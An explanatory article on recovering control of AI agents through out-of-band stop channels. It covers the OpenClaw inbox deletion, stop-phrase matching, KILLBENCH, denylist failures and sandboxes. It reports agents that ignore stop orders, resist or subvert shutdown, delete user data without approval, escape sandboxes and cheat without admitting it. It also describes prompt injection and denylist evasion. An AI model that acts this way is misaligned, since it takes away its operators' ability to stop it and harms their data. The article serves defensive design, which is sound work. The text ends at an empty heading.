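# Authenticated out-of-band recovery for AI agents whose reasoning may be compromised

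## Stopping an agent whose reasoning cannot be trusted

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it take actions such as sending email, editing files and running commands on a server. Out-of-band recovery means regaining control of an agent through a channel that bypasses the model's reasoning. The operator, the person entitled to direct the agent, uses that channel to stop it, remove its authority and return it to a known state. The recovery is authenticated if the channel also verifies that the order came from the operator.

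An operator usually stops an agent by typing "stop" into the window where the task began. This works only if the model reads the message and responds as intended, which the operator cannot count on once the agent has started to misbehave. Alternatives exist but are new. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

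### One message on its way through an agent

The model only turns text into more text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies its input text, runs the actions it requests and holds the settings. The model's context is the text it receives at one step, and it has a maximum length. Tools are functions the harness can run on request, such as a shell command or a web search. Credentials are the keys, tokens and logged-in sessions that make other systems accept those actions. Memory is stored text that the harness puts back into the context in later sessions. The harm from a bad decision depends largely on the harness. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a malicious policy hidden in a model may be inert without authority, whereas a clean model can do substantial harm inside a harness with too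 many privileges.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to tidy a mailbox, sees it deleting the wrong messages and writes, "Stop. Delete nothing more." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that this message would enter in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents have much the same loop at their core.

The harness adds the order to the end of the conversation, labels it as coming from the user and sends the whole conversation to the model. Up to this point, only ordinary software has acted. The model's output now determines what happens next, and it depends on how much weight the model gives the order relative to the original task and everything the tools have returned. The labels rank system and developer instructions above the user's, but they affect the outcome only to the extent that the model responds to them.

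The model's output also determines whether the agent stops, because it is either a closing message or a request for another tool call. If the model requests another deletion, the harness performs it with the credentials it holds, unless a setting makes it ask first, and the mail server receives a valid request. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, so the choice between stopping and continuing recurs on every pass.

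When the conversation in a long job approaches the maximum length, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter version. In most harnesses, the model doing the work writes that version, so the stop order remains only if the model includes it. The model also writes the closing message that reports what it has done.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models notice a stop order and how often they obey it. Agents running a routine health check on a server received a halt order after their first or second command. When the order arrived as a message in the conversation, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, acknowledged it in all 20 trials but never stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands, finished the check and only then mentioned the request. When the order arrived at the end of a command's output, they did not acknowledge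 it or stop in any of 20 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order appeared there. These rates are a poor guide to newer models, but they show that an order that usually halts one model can have no effect on another, and that a model may acknowledge an order and keep working.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

A model's reasoning is compromised when its decisions no longer follow the operator's intent, whether the cause is an attack or an accident.

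Outsiders can plant instructions in the text a model reads, an attack called prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. The attack works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and the material to work on. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this. In an agent, the planted line can lead to an action and not just a wrong score. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* warns that it can also stay in memory and influence later tasks long after the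 original source has gone.

An instruction can also be lost through compaction, because whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). With a reported inbox deletion in mind, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told (*Lost in Context Compaction*). Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Prohibitions such as "delete nothing more" seem especially likely to be lost. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries lost about 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of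 their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

The agent may also pursue a goal that the operator stated but did not mean. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent whose task is to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates because they require reboots, even though nobody has attacked it and none of its instructions are missing.

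In all three situations, an operator who opens the log may see the same valid tool calls under the agent's own identity. Matsuoka writes that several kinds of compromise can leave identical traces yet need different evidence and repairs. According to the joint guidance, such logs look legitimate and delay detection. Damage is not a dependable symptom either. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, but in 47 of those the agent happened to delete nothing.

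The causes can also be hard to tell apart. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that an outsider can bias compaction so that it deletes a rule, making an attack look like an accidental loss. Salle and colleagues saw agents break a benchmark's rules before the first compaction, and suggest that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule in its summary. The missing rule would then be a result of the misbehaviour, not its cause. Asking the agent will not settle which explanation is right. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every leading model tried to cheat and none reliably acknowledged it. An operator therefore has to be able to stop an agent before knowing what is wrong with it.

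### In-band and out-of-band

An in-band order reaches the agent as text that the model reads, so its effect depends on how the model responds. An out-of-band order travels through a channel that the agent neither interprets nor controls.

A stop order is in-band if it ends up in the model's context, whatever device, network or app carries it. A "stop" message sent from a second phone through a different chat service is therefore still in-band. A stop button in the original chat window can be out-of-band if pressing it makes separate software end the agent's process without waiting for the model to read anything.

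In a halfway case, Munirathinam wrapped the agent's loop in code that scans every tool result for the halt order and ends the loop when it finds one. The order still travels in tool output, where the OpenAI models had overlooked it, but ordinary code now handles it before the model can respond. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the same models had to cooperate. The perfect score follows from the design, as Munirathinam says, so the informative result is the gap between the two figures. The agent still has some control over the channel, because the code cannot act if the agent works outside the wrapped loop or never makes a call whose result contains the order.

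### Stopping, proving and restoring

That scanning code is also limited because anyone who can write the halt order into a tool result can stop the agent. The format has no field that proves who sent the order. Stopping an agent and authenticating the order are separate functions, and a system can do either well without the other. A forged stop order loses some work, but a forged order to resume or to approve a payment lets the forger use the agent's authority.

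Restoring a sound state is a third job. After an agent stops, there may still be planted text in its memory, a damaged summary in its context or a badly chosen goal in its settings, and a restart would bring the fault back. Diagnosis can wait until the agent has stopped but must happen before it restarts. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) explicitly separates these jobs. It describes a gate that holds or refuses an agent's actions. Whoever deploys the gate must provide proof that a decision came from the operator, and undoing completed actions is outside the design's scope.

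### Six requirements for a recovery path

A recovery path is the full process an operator uses to stop an agent, remove its authority and return it to a known state. A sound one meets six requirements.

1. It bypasses the model. No step may depend on the model reading an order and choosing to comply. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends checks that run between the model's choice of a tool and the call itself, because nothing in the context can switch them off. A component outside the model that can refuse an action, or refuse a request for model output, is an enforcement point.

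2. It authenticates the operator. Software has to be able to check who is speaking, for example by a digital signature, and the operator needs a trusted path, some assurance of dealing with the real control and not an imitation. A secret phrase is weak proof, since anyone who sees it once can repeat it.

3. It reaches everything the agent has started. Agents launch background jobs and sub-agents, and these can outlive the conversation that began them. Khan tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used open-source agent frameworks, and none fully delivered what the names of its controls imply. In all five that can ask for approval before an action, a parallel action went ahead while the run was supposedly waiting for an answer. Some cancelled runs completed an action after the framework had reported the cancellation. With live models in charge, actions slipped past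 the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs, although on more natural tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the gap stayed latent. Credentials outlast a stopped process as well. The NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, tells organisations to count keys, access grants and open sessions as part of the damage an agent could do.

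4. It works when other systems fail. The fault that makes an operator want to stop an agent may also have taken down the network or the login service. One answer is to fail closed: when the agent's software cannot reach the component that controls it, it refuses to act. (Failing open means carrying on.) Failing closed turns silence into a stop order, so an operator who cannot get a message through can still halt the agent by cutting the connection. This works only if the software asks for permission at every action, and the joint guidance warns about systems that check once at startup and then rely on a stale approval. The price is that a fault in the controlling component also halts healthy work, and not every designer accepts it. Munirathinam's format treats an unreadable order as a refusal, but the version for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers, fails open so that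 a fault cannot freeze the whole cluster.

5. The agent cannot alter it. An agent with a command line and broad credentials can change settings and end processes, including the ones that are there to control it. Munirathinam cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) in which several models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, up to 97% of the time even under an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* accordingly places the switch on a separate control plane, outside the harness. Backups need the same separation. If the agent's credentials can change them, Matsuoka notes, a rollback may reintroduce the fault or fail entirely.

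6. It shows the operator what really happened. The agent's closing message is model output, so the evidence has to come from the enforcement point or from the systems on which the agent acted. Frameworks can mislead an operator too: in Khan's tests it was possible to reject an action that had already taken place, or to receive notice of a timeout before the action went through anyway. *The Law of Stop* counts this as part of the stopping problem itself, because an agent that can corrupt the record can influence the decision about whether to stop it.

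## A stop message the agent had to read: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own computers and direct from a chat app. Yue's ran on a Mac mini, and she was sending it orders from her phone. Willison (2026) republished her posts about the incident, including a screenshot of the conversation.

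Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and propose messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing to them without her go-ahead. The agent had followed this instruction on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting without asking. The screenshot shows it running one mail command after another. Comments in the commands described trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and looping until the old mail was gone. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. The agent kept running commands even as she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03.

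Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails. Her last resort worked because an operating system can end a process without any action by the model, but she had to be close enough to reach the computer quickly.

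The usual explanation for the incident is context compaction, the shortening of a long history. Compaction can explain why the agent no longer waited for approval, but not why three orders in three minutes had no effect.

### How the agent lost the instruction

Yue believed that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that this made the agent lose her original instruction. The mail an agent fetches goes into its context alongside the conversation, so a large enough inbox forces the harness to shorten the whole context, including her instruction to wait. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so the agent's good behaviour there didn't show how it would behave after compaction.

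The screenshot fits her account. The mention of a keep list suggests that the agent still had the results of its sorting but had lost the condition attached to them. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in summaries of coding sessions, which keep the task and drop the restrictions. Nobody has published the summary from this session, so this remains an inference, but it is plausible because Wang and colleagues produced unapproved deletions in the same way.

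When Yue asked the agent what had happened, it apologised and said it would make her request a permanent rule. It wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware explains that the file's contents effectively survive compaction, but the rule is still text that the model has to follow, and the model can edit the file. If the agent's access had allowed it to read mail but not delete it, it could not have deleted her mail, regardless of what the summary left out.

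### Why the stop messages had no effect

Compaction removes old text, so it would not have removed Yue's new orders. What happened to them depended on how OpenClaw handles a message that arrives while the agent is working.

The harness first checks whether the message is a stop command. An update titled *Agents* preserves the source code for this check from before OpenClaw changed its list of stop commands. In that version, the harness strips any structural prefixes and surrounding spaces, ignores capitalisation and compares the whole message with "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. If the message matches and comes from an authorised sender, the harness ends the run, clears any queued messages and stops all sub-agents, including those started by other sub-agents. The model takes no part in this. If the message does not match, the harness treats it as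 ordinary conversation.

None of Yue's messages matched. Two contained the word "stop", but the rule required the message to contain only that word. With this code, sending just "stop" from her phone would have ended the run, as readers later pointed out to her.

An ordinary message then goes into a queue. OpenSoul's *Command Queue* (2026), from a fork (a separately maintained copy) of OpenClaw's code, reproduces the queue documentation as of 16 January. The default setting, "collect", holds messages that arrive during a run and gives them to the model as a single turn after the run ends. Under that setting, the model would not have read any of Yue's orders until it had finished deleting. On chat apps that support it, the harness shows a typing indicator as soon as a message joins the queue, so it can look as if a waiting order is about to be answered.

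The same documentation describes a setting called "steer", which inserts a message into the current run. If Yue had chosen it, the model probably read her orders and carried on anyway. Her posts do not mention her version of OpenClaw or her queue setting, so both accounts remain possible. It seems more likely that she had the default setting, "collect". The documentation of openskynet, another fork, still listed "collect" as the default in April, and Willison's description of the screenshot mentions no reply to her question at 6:00, although a model could also have read the question and ignored it.

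### A longer list of stop phrases

OpenClaw lengthened its list of stop phrases in release 2026.2.24. The code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added 14 phrases to the original six words, including "stop agent", "please stop", "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". It also made the harness remove punctuation at the end of a message, reduce repeated spaces to one and convert curly apostrophes to straight ones. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) also list stop words in other languages, including French, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, and the phrase "do not do that". The message must still match an entry in full.

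Applied to Yue's four messages, the old and new rules give these results:

| Time | Message | Original list | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing | Ordinary message | Ordinary message |
| 6:01 | Do not do that | Ordinary message | Stops the run |
| 6:02 | Stop don't do anything | Ordinary message | Stops the run |
| 6:03 | STOP OPENCLAW | Ordinary message | Stops the run |

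With the new list, her first order would have ended the run at 6:01. Ordinary code does the matching, so the model's reasoning cannot override it, even if the model has lost an instruction or been compromised by an attack. This is an improvement, but only for users who happen to type one of the listed phrases.

However, the result is weak evidence that the list will catch the next operator's message, because the new entries include Yue's own words. Someone watching an agent destroy their data is unlikely to remember the approved wording. The order in the earlier mailbox example, "Stop. Delete nothing more", matches nothing on the list and would go to the model. So would "stop stop stop", "stop deleting my email" or a misspelt "stpo". Even the apostrophe needed its own line of code, since a phone may insert a different character from the one on the list.

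Looser matching would catch more stop messages, but it would also end runs by mistake. If the harness stopped at any message containing "stop", then "Don't stop until the inbox is empty" would end the run, and so would a request for directions to a bus stop. Exact matching has the same problem to a lesser extent. "Do not do that" may be meant to correct one step rather than end the job. The developers evidently hesitated over that phrase, since the tests in the original code change required the harness not to treat it as a stop, but the release did treat it as one. "Wait" is ambiguous too, and OpenClaw's later help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, leaves it off the list and includes "halt".

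OpenClaw also has an "interrupt" setting, the loosest possible rule, under which any new message ends the current run. It would have stopped Yue's agent at 6:00, when she asked her question. But the harness then passes the newest message to the model, which would have started again with the same damaged summary, and even a passing remark ends the run. An accidental stop usually does less harm than a missed one, so it makes sense for a list to err on the side of stopping, but people will turn it off if it errs too often. Lists of forbidden commands force a similar choice between missing dangerous items and blocking harmless ones. A second language model could judge what the operator meant, but the stop would then depend on a model's interpretation again.

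A control that doesn't depend on wording avoids the problem. OpenClaw's web interface has a Stop button that calls the abort function directly, and its documentation describes typing "/stop" there as a way to abort "out-of-band". That description is fair, since the harness acts before the model reads anything. Both controls still depend on the harness working properly. In a chat app, the harness also has to identify the sender by their account, which is weaker proof than a digital signature. An abort may also leave running background processes that the agent has started. The help page tells users to ask the agent to kill these, so the operator has to rely on the model again.

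According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Command queue*, messages that match no phrase are now handled by default in "steer" mode, so the model receives them before its next decision. Tools already running finish first, and if the model has requested several actions in parallel, none is skipped. An order like Yue's would therefore reach the model much sooner than under the old default, but the model would still decide whether to obey it.

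### What a request can do that a kill switch cannot

There is still a good case for sending such a request. It takes little effort and can end work gracefully, whereas killing a process may leave a job half done with no account of what has changed. It may also be the only option for someone who does not control the harness. If a stranger's agent logs in to a server with valid credentials, the server's owner may be unable to tell it apart from a person, let alone shut it down.

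Munirathinam built the Recuse Signal, the source of the halt orders described earlier, for this situation. It is a one-line notice that a server sends through channels it already has, such as a login greeting or a database notice. The PostgreSQL version uses a small relay program and needs no change to the database. An agent that receives a halt may take only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, and should then report what it did and why it stopped. Each notice can carry an identifier, which gives the owner a record of the request. Munirathinam presents the signal as a courtesy between cooperating parties, like the robots.txt files that websites use to ask crawlers to stay out, and says explicitly that it is not a security barrier.

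The signal worked better as a request not to start. In 20 trials per model with a notice prohibiting automated access, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weights model, registered the notice in only three trials and withdrew in none of those. When the notice only advised caution or a slower pace, no agent withdrew in the 176 trials where they saw it, so the agents were not simply reacting to the format.

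Munirathinam attributes the difference to the fact that an agent at login has not yet invested in a task, so it has no unfinished work to weigh against the request. A model's behaviour at login did not reliably predict its behaviour mid-task. GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at login but never stopped during a server check. Gemini was the least compliant of the four at login, yet it usually stopped mid-task. In a further test on a simulated task, Gemini obeyed all 20 halt orders, while GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama-3.3-70B each obeyed at most five of 20. An operator would have to measure compliance for each model and each situation, and repeat the measurements whenever the model changed.

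Competing text can also override the signal. When GPT-4o's instructions claimed that the server's owner had authorised the check, it went ahead in four of five trials. Going ahead is right if the claim is true, but an attacker can write the same sentence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave more weight to the server's notice and still withdrew, though Munirathinam ran only two such trials with it.

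### KILLBENCH and the agent that should not stop

The Recuse Signal depends on the agent being willing to cooperate. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) examines the harder case of using a website to halt someone else's agent while it is doing harm. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web agents 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios, such as harassment and the collection of personal data, and places a stop message in the second page each agent visits. The models were GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and a Qwen3.5 variant without its safety training. Some agents could also process images, and some had instructions to ignore any stop message.

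The researchers compared four kinds of message: a direct command to halt, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters optimised against a different model, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard is a text that an automated search selected for how well it led models to conclude that their task was illegitimate.

Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the message, so counting every run would understate the message's effect. The main measure, the conditional halt rate, therefore excludes those runs. It equals *K* / (1 − *R*), where *K* is the share of all runs in which the agent halts as soon as it encounters the message and *R* is the share in which it had already refused. If 40% of runs end in an early refusal and the message halts another 30%, the rate is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

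On this measure AutoGuard averaged 47.1% and the direct command 46.3%, so a handwritten order did almost as well as an elaborate search. The legal notice averaged 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Results varied widely. AutoGuard halted 98% of runs with Grok-4.3 when the agent could process images. Averaged over all four messages, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. When the agent was instructed to ignore stop messages, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%. Any malicious operator who knows about such messages can add those instructions.

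Lee and colleagues also tested whether the messages stop legitimate agents, by running GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks. The agent completed 78.7% of them with no message, 0.8% with the direct command on the page, 1.6% with the legal notice and 22% with AutoGuard. The messages mostly stopped any agent that read them. This is the bus-stop problem again, except that here the model halts for text that should not concern it. The researchers suggest limiting the damage by placing messages only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment flows.

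In KILLBENCH, every agent that has not already refused sees the message, so the halt rates are upper bounds on what a website could achieve. Each result comes from a single run of the test set, and the benchmark records whether the agent halted, not whether the harm was prevented. The results do show that text alone can sometimes halt a current model in the middle of a harmful task, which is useful when a defender has no other way to stop it.

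A message on a web page that overrides an agent's task works the same way as prompt injection, so if developers succeed in training agents to ignore commands in the material they read, agents may ignore these stop messages too. Lee and colleagues recognise that a kill switch must survive such defences, and describe their messages as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for giving agents rules. An agent could then obey the site's owner without obeying everyone who can put text on the page.

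### Training models to accept a stop

Developers could also train models to comply when the right person tells them to stop. Researchers call a system's disposition to accept outside correction corrigibility. A major advantage is that this disposition would be present in every harness that runs the model, including those with no working stop button. A model can also interpret language that a list of stop phrases can't handle. It could distinguish the order "Stop. Delete nothing more" from a question about a bus stop, and could understand an order to stop deleting but finish the report.

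The large differences between models in these studies suggest that models can be improved. Munirathinam's agents sometimes acknowledged a halt and kept working. He attributes this to model training and agent design, since a clearer signal would not have helped. Making agents better at stopping may reduce their usefulness only slightly. He cites Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), who found that explicitly telling agents to quit when uncertain made them safer on a test with simulated tools, with a negligible loss of helpfulness. However, they tested an instruction, which does not show that training would make the behaviour reliable under pressure.

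Training cannot by itself provide a recovery path, because a trained model's decision to stop still depends on the reasoning that may have failed. In shutdown experiments, some models have resisted shutdown to finish their task. Lee and colleagues report that audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found signs that it recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without saying so, which makes good test results harder to trust. A model that obeyed every stop order would also obey forged ones, so training does not remove the need to verify the sender.

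Even a model that always obeys stop messages has to receive them in time. Yue's messages were probably waiting in OpenClaw's default queue. If so, the model would have finished deleting before it received them.

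## Command denylists in coding agents

A coding agent writes software and runs shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Approving every command by hand is slow, so some tools let the agent run any command that is not on a list of forbidden ones, called a denylist. The harness checks each command against the list before running it. Like OpenClaw's list of stop phrases, a denylist matches only the wording that someone thought to include.

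### Cursor's withdrawn list

The code editor Cursor had an auto-run mode in mid-2025 that let its built-in agent execute commands without asking, except those on the user's denylist. In July 2025, a user reported in *Agent Bypasses Denylist* that the agent had started a program on their list. They had listed it only because the agent kept launching their server when they didn't want it to. No attacker was involved, and the agent had written the command in a form that the list did not match.

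That same month Backslash Security, which sells protection for coding agents, warned that attackers could get past Cursor's denylist, and advised people to use the allowlist until Cursor dropped the denylist. An allowlist permits only the items on it, and anything else is refused or referred to a person.

The reports that Cursor withdrew the denylist are well supported. In the Cursor forum thread *Executes commands without permission*, positron complained that version 1.3.0 was running commands unasked, and someone who appears to be support staff replied that the "denylist is being deprecated". The Hacker News (2025) linked the withdrawal to version 1.3 and to Backslash's disclosure. Users later asked in *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?* where the setting had gone, and Cursor's current documentation describes no list of forbidden commands. The reason for the withdrawal is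 less certain because the forum reply does not give one, but the timing makes Backslash's explanation plausible.

### One effect, many commands

Cursor's problem is common to all denylists. A denylist blocks specific commands, but any number of other commands can have the same harmful effect. For example, someone who wants to keep an agent out of a password file would block the usual commands for displaying a file. But many other programs also open files, and a coding agent can write new ones, so the list is never complete.

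*One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) measured the gap in 1,709 denylists from public projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. It covers seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, changing their permissions, and changing their ownership. In the study's terms, a denylist blocks an operation if it stops at least one command that performs the operation, and fully blocks it only if it stops every command on the machine that can.

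The researchers gave a language model the documentation for each command on a standard Linux system and asked which of the seven operations the command could perform. Software then ran each suggestion in an isolated environment with marked files and checked whether the effect occurred, so the model's wrong guesses did not count. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that could perform it. The rate was sometimes lower among popular projects, but it stayed above 44% in every group.

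Most of the missing commands were not secret. A command was much more likely to be an overlooked way to perform an operation if a popular set of short help pages mentioned that operation (40.1%, against 5.7% for the rest). Denylist authors tended to miss commands that are less widely used. They also left out commands with several uses, perhaps deliberately, since banning those would interfere with ordinary work. Completing the lists would take a lot of work, because blocking every way to read a file required 217 more commands on average, and blocking every way to delete one required 54.

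These figures depend on a guess about what each list's author wanted. Someone who listed one delete command to avoid a common accident is counted as having tried to stop all deletion, which makes the lists look worse than they are. On the other hand, the study left out network operations and combinations of commands, and its model probably missed some ways around the lists. Even if the true rates are somewhat lower, a user could not assume that listing the obvious command for an operation blocks that operation.

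### What undecidability proves

A more sophisticated filter might try to predict what a command will do instead of comparing its text, but no filter can do this correctly for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

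No filter can examine every possible program in advance and always tell correctly whether it will delete a folder. Take any program that deletes nothing, and add a final instruction to delete the folder. The new program deletes the folder if and only if the original program finishes. A filter that was always right about the deletion could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which Turing proved impossible.

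Despite undecidability, a filter can still recognise many harmful programs, and it can block all of them if it refuses every program it cannot verify, though it will then refuse many harmless ones too. Undecidability also doesn't explain why the 1,709 lists failed, since they missed ordinary commands with documented effects. Nor does it put the same limit on a component that acts when the effect is about to happen. For example, an operating system can block a program's attempt to delete a folder without having predicted it.

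### Three hundred attempts

A filter that catches 99% of harmful commands will probably let one through if an agent makes enough attempts. If the filter misses each attempt with probability 1%, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This is about 50% for 69 attempts and about 95% for 300, and a busy agent may run hundreds of commands in a day.

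However, attempts against a denylist are not independent. A denylist treats a given command the same way every time, so 300 attempts at a listed command all fail, and an unlisted command succeeds on the first attempt. An attacker who has read the list may need only one attempt. Even an agent that nobody has attacked may improve its odds by trying a different command after each refusal. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

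Correlation can also make repeated attempts less successful than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for planted instructions aimed at Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. A likely explanation is that some tasks were easy to attack and others were nearly impossible, so further attempts on the harder ones achieved little.

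The 95% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real filter. Repeated attempts are still a concern, because in Anthropic's tests a success rate below 5% rose to well over half with enough tries.

### Allowlists and the Antigravity deletion

An allowlist handles unknown command forms much better than a denylist. A denylist permits any harmful command its author forgets, whereas if the author of an allowlist forgets a harmless command, the agent has to ask for permission or do without it.

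Allowlists still rely on software to interpret a command's text correctly. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that attackers could also bypass Cursor's allowlist before version 1.3 fixed the flaw. Broad entries are another weakness. Cursor found that allowing some apparently harmless programs gave agents more power than users wanted, because those programs can start others.

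Even a correctly matched command can act on the wrong target. In November 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the user, publicly identified as Tassos M, said the agent was trying to clear a project's cache and deleted the drive instead of the intended folder, and that attempts to recover the data largely failed. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent was in Turbo mode, in which it acts without checking with the user.

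The story is credible but rests largely on one person's account. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) relied on his Reddit posts, and Google said only that it was aware of the report and investigating. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) says the tool bypassed safeguards, but that summary is AI-generated. Turbo mode may have had no approval step to bypass. A user reported a similar loss of a C: drive in a July 2026 forum post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, which is also unconfirmed.

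Although no allowlist failed in the Antigravity case, an allowlist for that job might well permit the delete command, because deleting a folder is a normal way to clear a cache. The list would then also need to restrict the target, and the right target depends on the task. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) likewise argue that deciding whether an order to delete all temporary files in a project is safe requires knowledge of the project, which a pattern of forbidden text does not contain.

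### Limits on what a command can reach

Cursor decided to run commands in a sandbox instead of making its allowlist more detailed, and announced the change for version 2.0 in *Agent Sandboxing*. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system imposes on a program and everything it starts. The first version of Cursor's sandbox, for Macs, let commands read most of the disk but write only to the open project and a temporary folder, with no network access. The operating system checks each attempt to write a file or open a connection, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. If Antigravity's agent had been able to write only inside its project folder, a mistaken command to delete the drive would not have deleted anything outside it.

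A sandbox also reduces the number of approvals. Haugland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explain that people who have to approve every command soon stop reading the commands carefully. They report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This is Cursor's own figure, and it measures interruptions, not safety.

The current edition of Cursor's *Run Modes* describes three settings. "Run Everything" has no checks. "Allowlist" runs listed actions automatically, with an optional sandbox for other shell commands. "Auto-review", the recommended default since May 2026, runs listed actions immediately and puts other shell commands in the sandbox where possible. It sends all remaining actions to a classifier, a small language model that decides whether each one can go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can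 try another approach or ask the user.

Users can also tell the classifier in plain English which actions to block. These instructions work somewhat like a denylist, but they rely on a model's judgement instead of exact wording. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow actions it should block and block actions it should allow, and in July 2026 it stated that Auto-review "is not a security boundary". Cursor also suggests asking the agent to write these instructions, which means the agent can edit a file that governs its own review. A central team configuration overrides that file, so it is a better place for any rule that must still apply if the agent is compromised.

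Other tools have made similar choices. Zed, another code editor, sandboxes its agent's commands by default, and OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex, according to InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026). Of the 21 production agents that Wang, Li and Tian surveyed in April 2026, 16 let users limit an agent's scope, for example to certain folders, and 15 asked for approval while running. Denylists are still in use, however. Seqera's *Command approval* describes a mode for experienced users that runs all commands except those the tool considers dangerous.

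How well a sandbox protects files depends on its boundary. When a Cursor user opened their whole disk as the project, a reply in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* pointed out that confining the agent to the project then gave little protection. Files inside a normal project are also exposed, and one user complained that a sandboxed agent had deleted some of theirs. Agents can also escape the sandbox, as Anthropic has seen Claude models do while trying to be helpful.

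Restricting file access does little to prevent misuse of credentials that work elsewhere. An agent with network access and a valid database key may delete the database without touching a protected file on the user's computer. The remedy is to give the agent a key with fewer permissions, or no key at all. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. This protection therefore works without anyone having to identify the cause.

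### Testing policies outside the model

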